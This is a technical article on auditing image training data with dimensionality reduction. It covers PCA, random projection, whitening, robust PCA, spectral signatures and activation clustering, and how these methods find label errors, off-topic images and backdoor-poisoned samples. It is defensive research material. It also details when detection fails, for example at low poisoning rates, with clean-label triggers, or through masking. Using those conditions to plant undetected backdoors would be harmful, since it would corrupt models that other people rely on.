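# Dimensionality reduction for finding label errors and poisoned samples in training data

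## What a training-data audit looks for and how projection is used

Dimensionality reduction replaces each data point's long list of numbers with a shorter one while keeping some property of the original data, such as which points lie close together or the directions in which the data vary most. Statisticians have long used it to compress and plot data. People who maintain machine-learning datasets also use it to find training examples that are wrong, out of place or planted.

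A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples. In the simplest setting, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the label the model should learn to give it, such as "dog". Developers often gather the inputs from the web and get the labels from crowd workers, captions or another model, so mistakes get in, and attackers can tamper with the data. A million examples are too many for people to read one by one, so a first-pass audit ranks or groups them. People, or slower and more resource-intensive tools, can then begin with the most suspicious.

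### What counts as a bad example

A label error is an example whose recorded label is wrong by accident, like a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Even benchmark datasets contain such errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten popular datasets, from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (50 million doodles). Less curated data can have a much higher error rate. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, had medical crowd workers check 16,577 photographs of skin diseases whose labels came from atlas captions, and 32% of the labels were clearly wrong according to the pooled votes. That figure is uncertain, because dermatologists who rechecked a sample agreed with the crowd on only 67% of the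 label judgements.

An outlier is an example whose representation (the vector of numbers that stands for it in the audit) lies far from most of the data or from the rest of its class. A presentation slide in a folder of skin photographs would be an outlier. The same skin collection held 613 off-topic images, about 4% of the total, including diagrams, laboratory equipment and badly blurred shots. A good photograph of a very rare disease may lie just as far out, but it belongs in the collection. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) use "off-topic" only for images included by mistake, and note that one search may find both these and valid rare cases. Someone therefore still has to decide whether each outlier is a bad example.

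A poisoned sample is an example that someone planted or altered on purpose to change what a model learns. For example, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Much of the research concerns a narrower aim, the backdoor, which is a behaviour learned from poisoned samples that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first demonstration on images, BadNets in 2017, the poisoned samples carried a small patch and a changed label, and the resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch.

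Whether a poisoned sample's label fits its content matters a great deal to an auditor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls a sample dirty-label when the two don't match, as in a picture of a truck labeled "deer". In a clean-label sample, such as a picture of a deer labeled "deer", the attacker has changed only the content, often too slightly for anyone to notice. An attacker can also change only the labels, as in the FLIP attack that Dey and Islam (2026) study in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. With 3% of the training labels flipped in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model did what the attacker wanted on 99.7% of triggered test images (the attack success rate).

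Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, found that human inspectors beat automated tools by a wide margin when an attack had changed labels, but did little better than random selection when it had changed only the content. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), 48 professional annotators in that study looked at samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the content-only poison. *HalluProbe* (2026) points out that automated checks for inconsistent labels are also poor at finding this kind of poison. However, these clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples to work, according to NIST, so there are more for an audit to find.

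### From example to decision

The audit starts by turning every example into a representation, often a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The usual way is to run the input through a neural network and read off the values in one of its inner layers. Dey and Islam get 384 numbers per image from one network and 64 from another. Two examples count as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a common measure of this is the cosine similarity,

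$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The next step is projection, which is any rule that replaces a representation with a vector of fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods that produce a map, a two-dimensional scatter plot meant to keep near neighbours in the data close together. Some audits have no separate projection step. For example, SelfClean, an image-cleaning tool built by Gröger and colleagues, measures distances between full representations. It still reduces the many dimensions to one score per example, because a ranking needs a single number for each.

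After obtaining the vectors, the auditor computes scores or looks at the map. The nearest neighbours of an example are the *k* other examples closest to it. If 18 of the 20 nearest neighbours of a picture labelled "dog" are labelled "cat", the picture's label is worth checking. A cluster is a group of examples that lie closer to one another than to the rest of the data. A small, tight cluster off to one side of its class may be poisoned samples that share a trigger, or it may be harmless repetition, such as forty photographs of the same dog.

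Somebody therefore has to inspect the flagged samples. Northcutt and colleagues found their candidates by comparing labels with a classifier's predicted probabilities, without any projection, but their checks give a rough idea of how many flags are real errors. Five crowd workers looked at each candidate, which counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the recorded label. On average 51% of the candidates were errors, but the share varied widely, with 82 of 93 in a set of newsgroup posts, 2,916 of 5,440 in the photograph collection ImageNet, and 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10. Inspecting the flagged samples is still less work than checking everything. For SelfClean, Gröger and colleagues estimate that working down the ranking cuts the inspection effort by a factor of 5 to 50.

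The auditor then decides whether to correct, remove or keep each flagged example. A cat labeled "dog" needs a new label, while a slide that doesn't belong in the dataset is removed. A valid example of a rare disease is kept, which is why Gröger and colleagues warn against treating a flag as a suggestion to delete. A clean-label poisoned sample has no wrong label to correct, so the auditor will normally remove it.

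### Where the representation comes from

Every later step works on the representation, so the choice of its source matters. The simplest source is the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel. This requires no network, but distance between pixel vectors is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Zeng and colleagues tried to select clean CIFAR-10 images by taking those closest to the average image of their class. Under a label-flipping attack, 92% of the selected images were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection. Under two attacks that altered only image content, the method did the same as random selection (90%), and against BadNets it did slightly worse.

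A general pretrained network is one that somebody else has trained on a large outside dataset. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled web images, is a common choice. The suspect labels cannot have distorted such a network because it was not trained on them, but it is weaker on unfamiliar material. Nearest neighbours under DINOv2 give the right class for 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images, but Dey and Islam caution that useful neighbourhoods may not form at all for medical scans or satellite pictures.

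An auditor can instead train a network on the dataset itself without its labels, for example to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. Gröger and colleagues compared such a network with the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet. They added known faults to STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, and measured average precision, which is high when the bad examples are near the top of the ranking. For off-topic images, the network trained on the dataset scored 27.4% and the pretrained network scored 13.7%. The pretrained network did better on label errors, with 69.5% against 24.8%, presumably because ImageNet is far larger and its pictures resemble those in STL-10.

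The last option is a network trained on the suspect data, labels included. Auditors often have one already, since it is the model they are worried about. Dey and Islam tested how this choice affects detection by changing only the representation. They used FLIP to flip 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, mostly relabelling dogs as cats, and scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The check reached 0.546 on representations from a small network trained on the flipped labels, 0.967 on DINOv2 representations, and 0.995 on representations from the same small network trained on correct labels. The architecture was therefore adequate, and the low score came from fitting the flipped labels, which moved the mislabelled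 dogs in among the cats.

Networks trained on the suspect data can still be useful. When Dey and Islam ran a method that ignores labels within a class and splits the class into two clusters, the earlier result reversed, with the method scoring 0.903 on the poisoned network and 0.122, far below chance, on DINOv2. Training on the poisoned data had created the structure this method looks for, and DINOv2 had no such training.

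Whatever the source, a projection cannot show what the representation has already discarded. Information theory has an exact form of this, the data processing inequality. Let *B* record which examples are bad, *X* be the whole dataset with its labels, *R* the representations with the labels, and *P* the projected points with the labels. If *R* comes from *X* and *P* from *R*, without further access to *B*, then

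$$I(B;P)\le I(B;R)\le I(B;X),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is about information and not about visibility. Training or projection can make a faint trace much easier to see, provided that the trace is still there.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10, trained one network with the labels and another without them, and drew t-SNE maps of both. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster in the network trained with labels, under both wrong-label and clean-label attacks, but lay among images of their true class in the other network. They attribute this difference to the heavily altered copies of each picture used in training without labels, because the alterations damage the trigger.

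For wrong-label poison that loss does the auditor no harm. A truck labelled "deer" now sits among trucks, and its neighbours' labels give it away, as *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) argues. A clean-label sample is another matter, because its position and its label now agree. If the trigger has really gone from the representation, no projection will bring it back. (The maps alone don't prove that it has gone, since a trace may survive in the full vectors without forming a visible cluster in two dimensions.)

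### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall is the share of bad examples that an audit flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. An audit can have high recall and low precision, and usually does when bad examples are rare.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 250 are bad. An audit that catches 90% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will flag 225 bad examples and about 4,990 clean ones.

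| | Bad | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 4,988 | 5,213 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 94,762 | 94,787 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

The audit flags about 5,200 examples, of which 225 are bad, a precision of 4.3%. Random inspection would find one bad example in 400, while the audit finds one in 23, which is about 17 times better. A reviewer who reads all the flagged examples covers 5% of the data and sees 90% of the bad examples. Automatically deleting every flagged example would discard about 22 clean examples for every bad one and leave 25 bad ones in the data.

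Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of clean examples flagged and ε for the share of the data that is bad (the poisoning rate, if the bad examples are poisoned). Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon+f(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With the same *r* and *f*, precision is 49% when one example in 20 is bad and under 0.2% when one in 10,000 is. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could have controlled that small a share of a web-scale image collection. At such low rates, the advantage over random inspection stays close to *r*/*f*, which is 18 here. To make half the flags correct in the worked example, the auditor would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.23%.

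Precision also means little without the base rate. In the skin-disease collection, Gröger and colleagues counted how many of the top 100 images in each ranking actually had the problem it was meant to find. SelfClean's top 100 included 52 off-topic images, compared with about four expected from random picks. For label errors, no method's top 100 included more than 35, compared with 32 expected from random picks.

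The number of clean images deleted also varies widely between audits with similar recall. In another FLIP test, where the attack mostly turned trucks into "deer", Dey and Islam compared how many images each method had to delete to catch at least 90% of the 1,500 flipped labels. An audit on DINOv2 representations removed 1,419 images, 69 of them clean. SPECTRE, a detector that searches the representations of the poisoned network, removed 10,000, of which 8,555 were clean. The cutoffs in this comparison were chosen using knowledge of which labels had been flipped, which a real auditor does not have.

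## When a bad minority stands out under linear projection

Whether a linear projection exposes a group of bad examples depends mostly on how many there are and how far their mean is from the mean of the clean examples. For PCA, a short calculation shows this dependence and explains most of the method's failures.

### The direction of greatest variance

Suppose *n* examples have representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of *d* numbers each. PCA starts from their mean $\hat\mu$ and their covariance matrix,

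$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is a *d* × *d* table with the variance of each number in the representation on the diagonal and the tendency of each pair to vary together elsewhere. For any vector *v* of length 1, $v^\top\hat\Sigma v$ is the variance of the examples along *v*. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance. It is an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$, meaning that $\hat\Sigma v=\lambda v$, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Keeping *k* components replaces each representation with its *k* coordinates along them.

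Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show that the *k* directions that keep the most variance are also the ones from which the original points can be rebuilt with the least squared error. They also note that finding the top *k* directions takes on the order of *knd* operations. For one direction with *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 5,000 that is about 20 million, which is little work for a first-pass audit. (These are the sizes that Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, worked with for one class of CIFAR-10, and the examples below use them too.)

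PCA doesn't use labels, so auditors usually run it on one class at a time. A group of bad examples then affects the result only through the variance it adds.

### What a shifted minority adds

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, calculated this added variance. Let a fraction ε of a class be bad. The clean examples have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the bad ones have mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $\Sigma_b$, and the shift is $\Delta=\mu_b-\mu_c$. The mean of the whole class is $\mu_c+\varepsilon\Delta$, so the clean mean lies $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ away from it on one side and the bad mean lies $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ away on the other. Measured around the class mean, the spread of the clean group is $\Sigma_c+\varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and that of the bad group is $\Sigma_b+(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting the groups by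 their shares and adding gives

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_c+\varepsilon\Sigma_b+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

The last term adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2\cos^2\theta$ along a direction at angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$, and none at right angles to $\Delta$. Suppose both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the shift $\|\Delta\|$ is $11\sigma$. The variance along $\Delta$ then rises from $\sigma^2$ to about $6.7\sigma^2$ if 5% of the examples are bad, but only to $1.12\sigma^2$ if 0.1% are.

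If the variance within the groups really were the same in every direction, any shift at all would make Δ the top direction. Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so let σ² now stand for the largest variance that either group has in any direction. The variance along the top direction can't be less than the variance along Δ, which is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. It also can't be more than σ² plus whatever the shift adds there. Putting the two together gives

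$$\cos^2\theta\;\ge\;1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where θ is the angle between the top direction and Δ. As the shift grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 and the top direction turns towards Δ.

In a wrong-label attack, the shift combines the trigger with the ordinary difference between the classes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) models two classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker takes examples from the class at −μ, adds a trigger vector *t*, and relabels them as members of the class at μ, so their shift within that class is *t* − 2μ. A clean-label sample already belongs to its class, so only the altered content can shift it, which is one reason to expect PCA to work less well against clean-label poison.

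The calculation assumes that the bad examples are displaced in roughly the same direction. Label errors from nine different classes may each lie far from the class mean, but their displacements partly cancel, so Δ is small.

### How large a shift is enough

Tran and colleagues turned the bound on the angle into a condition for detection. They score each example by its distance from the class mean along the top direction and ask for a cutoff that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of the bad ones fall short of. Such a cutoff exists, according to their lemma, if

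$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 5%, the shift must be at least √120 σ, or about 11σ. At ε = 0.1%, it must be at least about 77σ, because a smaller group adds less variance for the same shift.

The 5% case shows how the proof works. The bound puts cos²θ at 0.82 or more, so the two group means are at least 9.9σ apart along the top direction. When they are exactly that far apart, the clean mean is 0.5σ from the class mean and the bad mean is 9.4σ from it on the other side. With a cutoff 5σ from the class mean, an example from either group must be at least about 4.5σ from its own group's mean to land on the wrong side. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, allows at most 1/4.5², or about 5%, of each group to be that far out.

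Recall is above 1 − ε and the share of clean examples flagged is below ε, but together these guarantee only that more than half of the flagged examples are bad, whatever ε is. The guarantee is this weak because Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distributions. If the data were Gaussian, fewer than one clean example in 10,000 would cross the cutoff in the case above.

For the same reason, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants "somewhat arbitrary". Their measurements seem to fall short of it. With 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the condition requires a shift of 8.1σ. A rough calculation from the means and singular values they report gives a shift of at most about 4σ for planes labelled as birds and 5.6σ for cars labelled as cats. Yet in their main CIFAR-10 tests at this poisoning rate, which used the same type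 of network (a ResNet), the method missed at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images. With a VGG network, it missed 23 in one test.

### When there are few examples for each dimension

So far Σ has been the true covariance, the one an auditor would get from unlimited data. An estimate from *n* examples also contains chance variation, which is large when *d* is not much smaller than *n*. Even if the data has no structure and its variance is σ² in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance spread out between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2\sigma^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2\sigma^2$, according to the Marčenko–Pastur law. With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 5,000, the largest is about 3.6σ², so PCA would show a direction with 3.6 times the true variance purely by chance.

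A bad group has to stand out from this. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that the largest eigenvalue changes its behaviour abruptly at a critical strength of the signal. Below that strength it stays at the edge of the noise. Their paper is about eigenvalues of complex Gaussian data, whereas an auditor needs to know where the eigenvector points. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, cover that for any fixed matrix of low rank with Gaussian noise added. A shifted minority fits their setting, since the centred group means all lie on one line and so form a matrix of rank one. Write

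$$s=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad c=\frac{d}{n}.$$

When *d* and *n* are both large, the squared cosine between the estimated top direction and Δ tends to

$$\cos^2\theta\to\frac{s^2-c}{s\,(s+c)}\quad\text{if } s>\sqrt{c},\qquad\text{and to }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

Baron (2026) derives an equivalent formula in *Random matrix theory*. With 5% bad examples and the sizes above, *s* exceeds √*c* when the shift is larger than about 4.4σ.

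| Bad share ε | Bad examples in 5,000 | Shift that meets Tran and colleagues' condition | Shift at the finite-sample threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 5% | 250 | 11.0σ | 4.4σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5σ | 9.6σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77.5σ | 30.1σ |

(The last row stretches a theory of large numbers to five examples, so its threshold is only a rough guide.)

The threshold is lower than Tran and colleagues' condition because passing it guarantees only that the top direction has some correlation with Δ. At ε = 5% and a shift of 5σ, just past the threshold, the squared cosine is 0.25, so the estimated direction is 60° off. The two groups are only 2.5 standard deviations apart along that direction, and many of the 250 bad examples would be hard to tell from the 4,750 clean ones. The squared cosine rises to 0.72 at 8σ and 0.85 at 11σ.

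The assumptions also differ. The threshold assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, which Baron warns is unlikely in applications. The condition allows any distribution whose variance stays below σ², but it does not depend on *d* or *n*. Tran and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, which requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ examples. With the sizes used here, *d*/ε alone is about 82,000, far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class, so PCA's success on such a class is an experimental result that this theorem does not guarantee.

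More data and shorter representations both lower the threshold. At ε = 5%, a shift of 3σ becomes detectable in principle when the dataset grows from 5,000 to about 22,400 examples. For 5,000 images, the threshold falls from 4.4σ to 2.4σ with 384 numbers per image, the size of the DINOv2 representations that Dey and Islam used, provided that the shorter representation preserves the shift. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* restates Johnstone and Lu's result that the estimated direction becomes exact only as *d*/*n* goes to zero.

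An auditor who doesn't know σ can estimate the noise level with the permutation methods that Bandeira and colleagues describe. These methods randomly shuffle the entries within each column of the data matrix to destroy any linear structure, then recompute the singular values. A component counts as signal only if its singular value exceeds the largest one from the shuffled matrix. A component that passes can reflect any kind of structure, so it may just as well separate close-ups from distant shots as poisoned images from clean ones.

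Plain PCA fails below the threshold, but other methods may still work. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) proves that when there are many clusters, the data can contain enough information to find them even below the threshold, but conjectures that finding them is computationally hard. A high poisoning rate does not guarantee detection either. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports spectral scores close to chance (an AUROC of 0.545) on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, and offers no explanation.

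### Why random directions do worse

Unlike PCA, which chooses directions of high variance, random projection chooses directions at random. The squared length of Δ is shared among *d* perpendicular directions, and a random direction gets an average share, so the shift along it is typically about $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt d$. With *d* = 4,096, a shift of 11σ shrinks to 0.17σ. The spread within each group can still be as large as σ, so the two groups overlap almost entirely. A map made from two random directions is hardly better, with a shift of about 0.24σ. In Tran and colleagues' plots, a random direction did not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

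Random projection has a good reputation for keeping distances intact, but only when it keeps many dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that some linear map to *k* dimensions changes every squared distance among *n* points by at most a fraction δ, provided that *k* is large enough. In the form that Bandeira and colleagues prove,

$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{\delta^2/2-\delta^3/3}$$

is sufficient, whatever the original dimension. For 5,000 points this comes to 409 dimensions if errors of 50% are acceptable and 1,966 if the limit is 20%.

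No other map can do much better in general. In *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved that some sets of points need on the order of $\log n/\delta^2$ dimensions under any map, linear or not, for nearly all values of δ of interest. In *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, Jain (2026) proved that $\min\{d,\,n-1,\,\log(2+\delta^2 n)/\delta^2\}$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, are always enough. Earlier work by Larsen and Nelson and by Alon and Klartag had shown that some sets of points need that many. So no method of reducing data to two dimensions can preserve all distances for every dataset.

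Random projection is still useful in audits for quickly shortening representations before a neighbour search or PCA. However, shortening them makes a bad group harder to detect, because the variance the group adds shrinks in proportion to *k* while the threshold √(*k*/*n*) falls more slowly. A 5% group shifted by 11σ would drop below the threshold if the auditor kept fewer than about 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. One advantage of random directions is that an auditor can fix them before any data arrive, so the data cannot influence them.

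### Natural variation larger than the bad signal

The σ² in Tran and colleagues' condition is the largest variance in any direction, which may be unrelated to the bad examples. Suppose lighting differs a lot between the photographs in a class, so that the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along every other. A 5% bad group lies 8 units away at right angles to the lighting direction. It raises the variance along Δ from 1 to about 4, but the variance along the lighting direction is 100. The first principal component is therefore lighting, and the bad examples look like all the others along it. An auditor who knew to look along Δ would see two groups 8 standard deviations apart.

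The remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction. With the mean and covariance of the clean examples, the rescaled representation is

$$z=\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(x-\mu_c).$$

In the example, this reduces the lighting variance from 100 to 1 and leaves the variance along Δ at 4, so Δ becomes the top direction. The earlier conditions then apply with σ = 1 for the clean group and a shift of size $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}\Delta}$. Hayase and colleagues built their detector SPECTRE around this step after finding that the separating direction often had low variance in their data.

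Whitening with the covariance of all the examples, clean and bad, sets the variance to 1 in every direction, including Δ, so PCA can't distinguish Δ from any other direction. The auditor needs the covariance of the clean examples alone, but doesn't know which examples are clean.

Whitening also magnifies estimation errors. In structureless data with *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 5,000, the smallest estimated eigenvalue is about 0.009σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction. Rescaling by the estimates would stretch some directions about ten times too much, so it makes sense to reduce the number of dimensions before whitening.

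### A lone outlier off the retained directions

A single odd example is a bad group with ε = 1/*n*. Suppose a class of 5,000 photographs contains a presentation slide whose representation lies 20σ from the mean. The slide adds 400σ²/5,000 = 0.08σ² to the variance in its direction, which is far too little for a principal component to align with it. By the finite-sample formula, the slide would need to lie about 67σ from the mean for that to happen. If its direction is at right angles to the components that PCA keeps, its coordinates along them are close to zero, and a plot of the first two components shows it near the middle, among the most typical photographs.

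What gives it away is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between an example and its best approximation from the retained components $v_1,\dots,v_k$:

$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat\mu\|^2-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(v_j^\top(x_i-\hat\mu)\big)^2 .$$

PCA chooses its components to minimize the sum of these errors, so an example with a large error doesn't fit the main patterns in the data.

Reconstruction error works less well for long representations because it also includes the noise from every discarded dimension. If PCA keeps 50 of 4,096 dimensions and the noise in the rest is Gaussian with variance σ², the errors of normal examples average 4,046σ² with a standard deviation of about 90σ². The slide adds 400σ², which puts it more than four standard deviations above the average. An example 10σ out adds only 100σ², or roughly one standard deviation, which is too little to stand out. In a 384-dimensional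 representation, 100σ² would be nearly four standard deviations.

A poisoned group shows the opposite pattern if it is large enough for PCA to keep the direction in which it differs. Its members then have extreme coordinates but ordinary reconstruction errors. An auditor who computes only one of the two scores can miss either the slide or the poisoned group.

### Outliers that move the directions themselves

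PCA works with squared distances, so a few extreme examples can outweigh thousands of normal ones. A single corrupted file 1,000σ from the mean adds 200σ² to the variance of a class of 5,000, while a 5% group shifted by 11σ adds less than 6σ². The first component then points toward the corrupted file, and the poisoned group affects the second component at best. The auditor can easily fix this by removing the file and running PCA again.

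It is harder when the outliers form a group, because they inflate the variance against which the auditor measures them. Take the squared distance of the bad mean from the class mean along Δ and divide it by the variance of all the examples in that direction. If both groups have variance σ² there, the result is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\|\Delta\|^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2}\;<\;\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

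At ε = 5%, the group's mean never appears more than √19 (about 4.4) standard deviations from the overall mean, however far away the group is. At ε = 20%, the limit is 2, which is unremarkable for a clean example. Statisticians call this effect masking.

Robust PCA refers to methods that limit the influence of a minority of extreme examples on the estimated directions. A simple version fits the components, sets aside the examples farthest from the fit, and fits again. Another approach robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority and uses the eigenvectors of that covariance as the components. The bad examples then contribute little to the components and stand out by their distance from a fit to the clean data. Whitening needs the same robust covariance estimate.

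Hayase and colleagues use an estimator of this kind. When the clean data are Gaussian and an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the sample, its relative error in the covariance is of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, however far away the corrupted examples lie. This guarantee requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is nearly 7 billion for *d* = 4,096 and ε = 5%. Their method, SPECTRE, therefore begins with ordinary PCA and keeps *k* dimensions for the robust step. Even *k* = 20 would require about 160,000 examples, so 5,000 are far too few for the guarantee to apply. The first projection may discard the direction that separates the poison if *k* is too small, but the covariance estimate becomes unreliable if *k* is too large.

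## Detecting backdoored images from directions and clusters

The bounds above apply to fixed representations. Since 2018, image backdoor detectors have relied on training with the suspect data to separate the poisoned images from the rest of their class.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues built a complete cleaning procedure around the top principal component. The auditor sets an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned images in a class and then follows these steps:

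1. Train a network on the suspect data, labels included.
2. For one class, take the representations of all its images from a late layer.
3. Find their top principal component *v*, and give each image the score $\tau_i=\big((x_i-\hat\mu)^\top v\big)^2$.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the limit allows for.
5. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

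The factor of 1.5 allows for clean images that happen to score high, but it makes the procedure wasteful. With a limit of 500 poisoned images per class, it deletes 7,500 CIFAR-10 images, and if only one class contains poison, at least 7,000 of those are clean. Even so, the network's accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92–93% in the paper's experiments.

In these experiments, 250 or 500 images from another class were added to the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class. Every added image had the wrong label and a small trigger, such as a single brown pixel or an X-shaped mark.

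The singular values of the centred representations suggest what the poison adds. Adding 500 planes labelled "bird" to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding 500 cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The variance along a direction is the square of its singular value divided by the number of images, so the variance along the top direction became 1.7 times as large for the birds and 3.1 times as large for the cats. The old values seem to have moved down one place. The top two for the clean birds were 1,194 and 1,116, and the second and third for the poisoned class were 1,207 and 1,130. This is what one would expect if the poison created a new direction of variation and left the others almost unchanged.

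Before cleaning, the trigger worked on between 74% and nearly 100% of test images. After cleaning and retraining, its success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter missed the most images where the backdoor was weakest. It left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place in the test with a 74% success rate, but none in a test with 99.8%. Those 57 did little harm, since the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. This pattern fits Tran and colleagues' explanation that, because the trigger alone predicts the label, a network amplifies the trigger in its representations when it learns the backdoor, and does so less when it learns the backdoor poorly.

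The same calculation failed on raw pixels, where there is no such amplification. The signal was too weak even when the random flips and shifts of normal training were switched off to keep the trigger in one place. A one-pixel trigger changes 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas two ordinary pictures of birds differ in nearly all of them. The length of the representation could not replace the top direction either, because the lengths for poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily.

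Large natural variation within a class can hide poisoned images, but it did not when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added cars with a trigger. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight tests. When they instead added pets with a trigger to the car class, the filter missed at most 6.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the score as a first pass in a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each party scores its own examples before the later cleaning steps. This version leaves out the square and flags only scores far above the mean. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples could just as well score far below the mean unless something else fixes the sign.

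### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a separate group instead of a direction. They also train a network on the suspect data, but they take the values in its last hidden layer (the activations) and reduce them to 10 dimensions, separately for each class. They do this with independent component analysis (ICA), a linear projection onto directions chosen to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. ICA worked better than PCA in their tests, and 6 or 14 dimensions worked about as well as 10. The *k*-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters, assigning each image to the cluster with the nearer mean.

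The algorithm returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so someone has to decide whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to do this:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it classify the cluster's images. Divide the number that get their recorded label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poison, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks like a stop sign to a network that never saw the trigger.
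- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split into similar halves, while a poisoned class splits into a large and a small part. This requires a guess at the largest share an attacker could have poisoned.
- **Silhouette score.** For an image at average distance *a* from its own cluster and *b* from the other one, compute $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, then average over the class. A high score means that two clusters fit the data well. Without trusted clean data to compare with, they suggest a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15.

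They applied all three to ten classes, nine of images and one of film reviews, in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |
| Share in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

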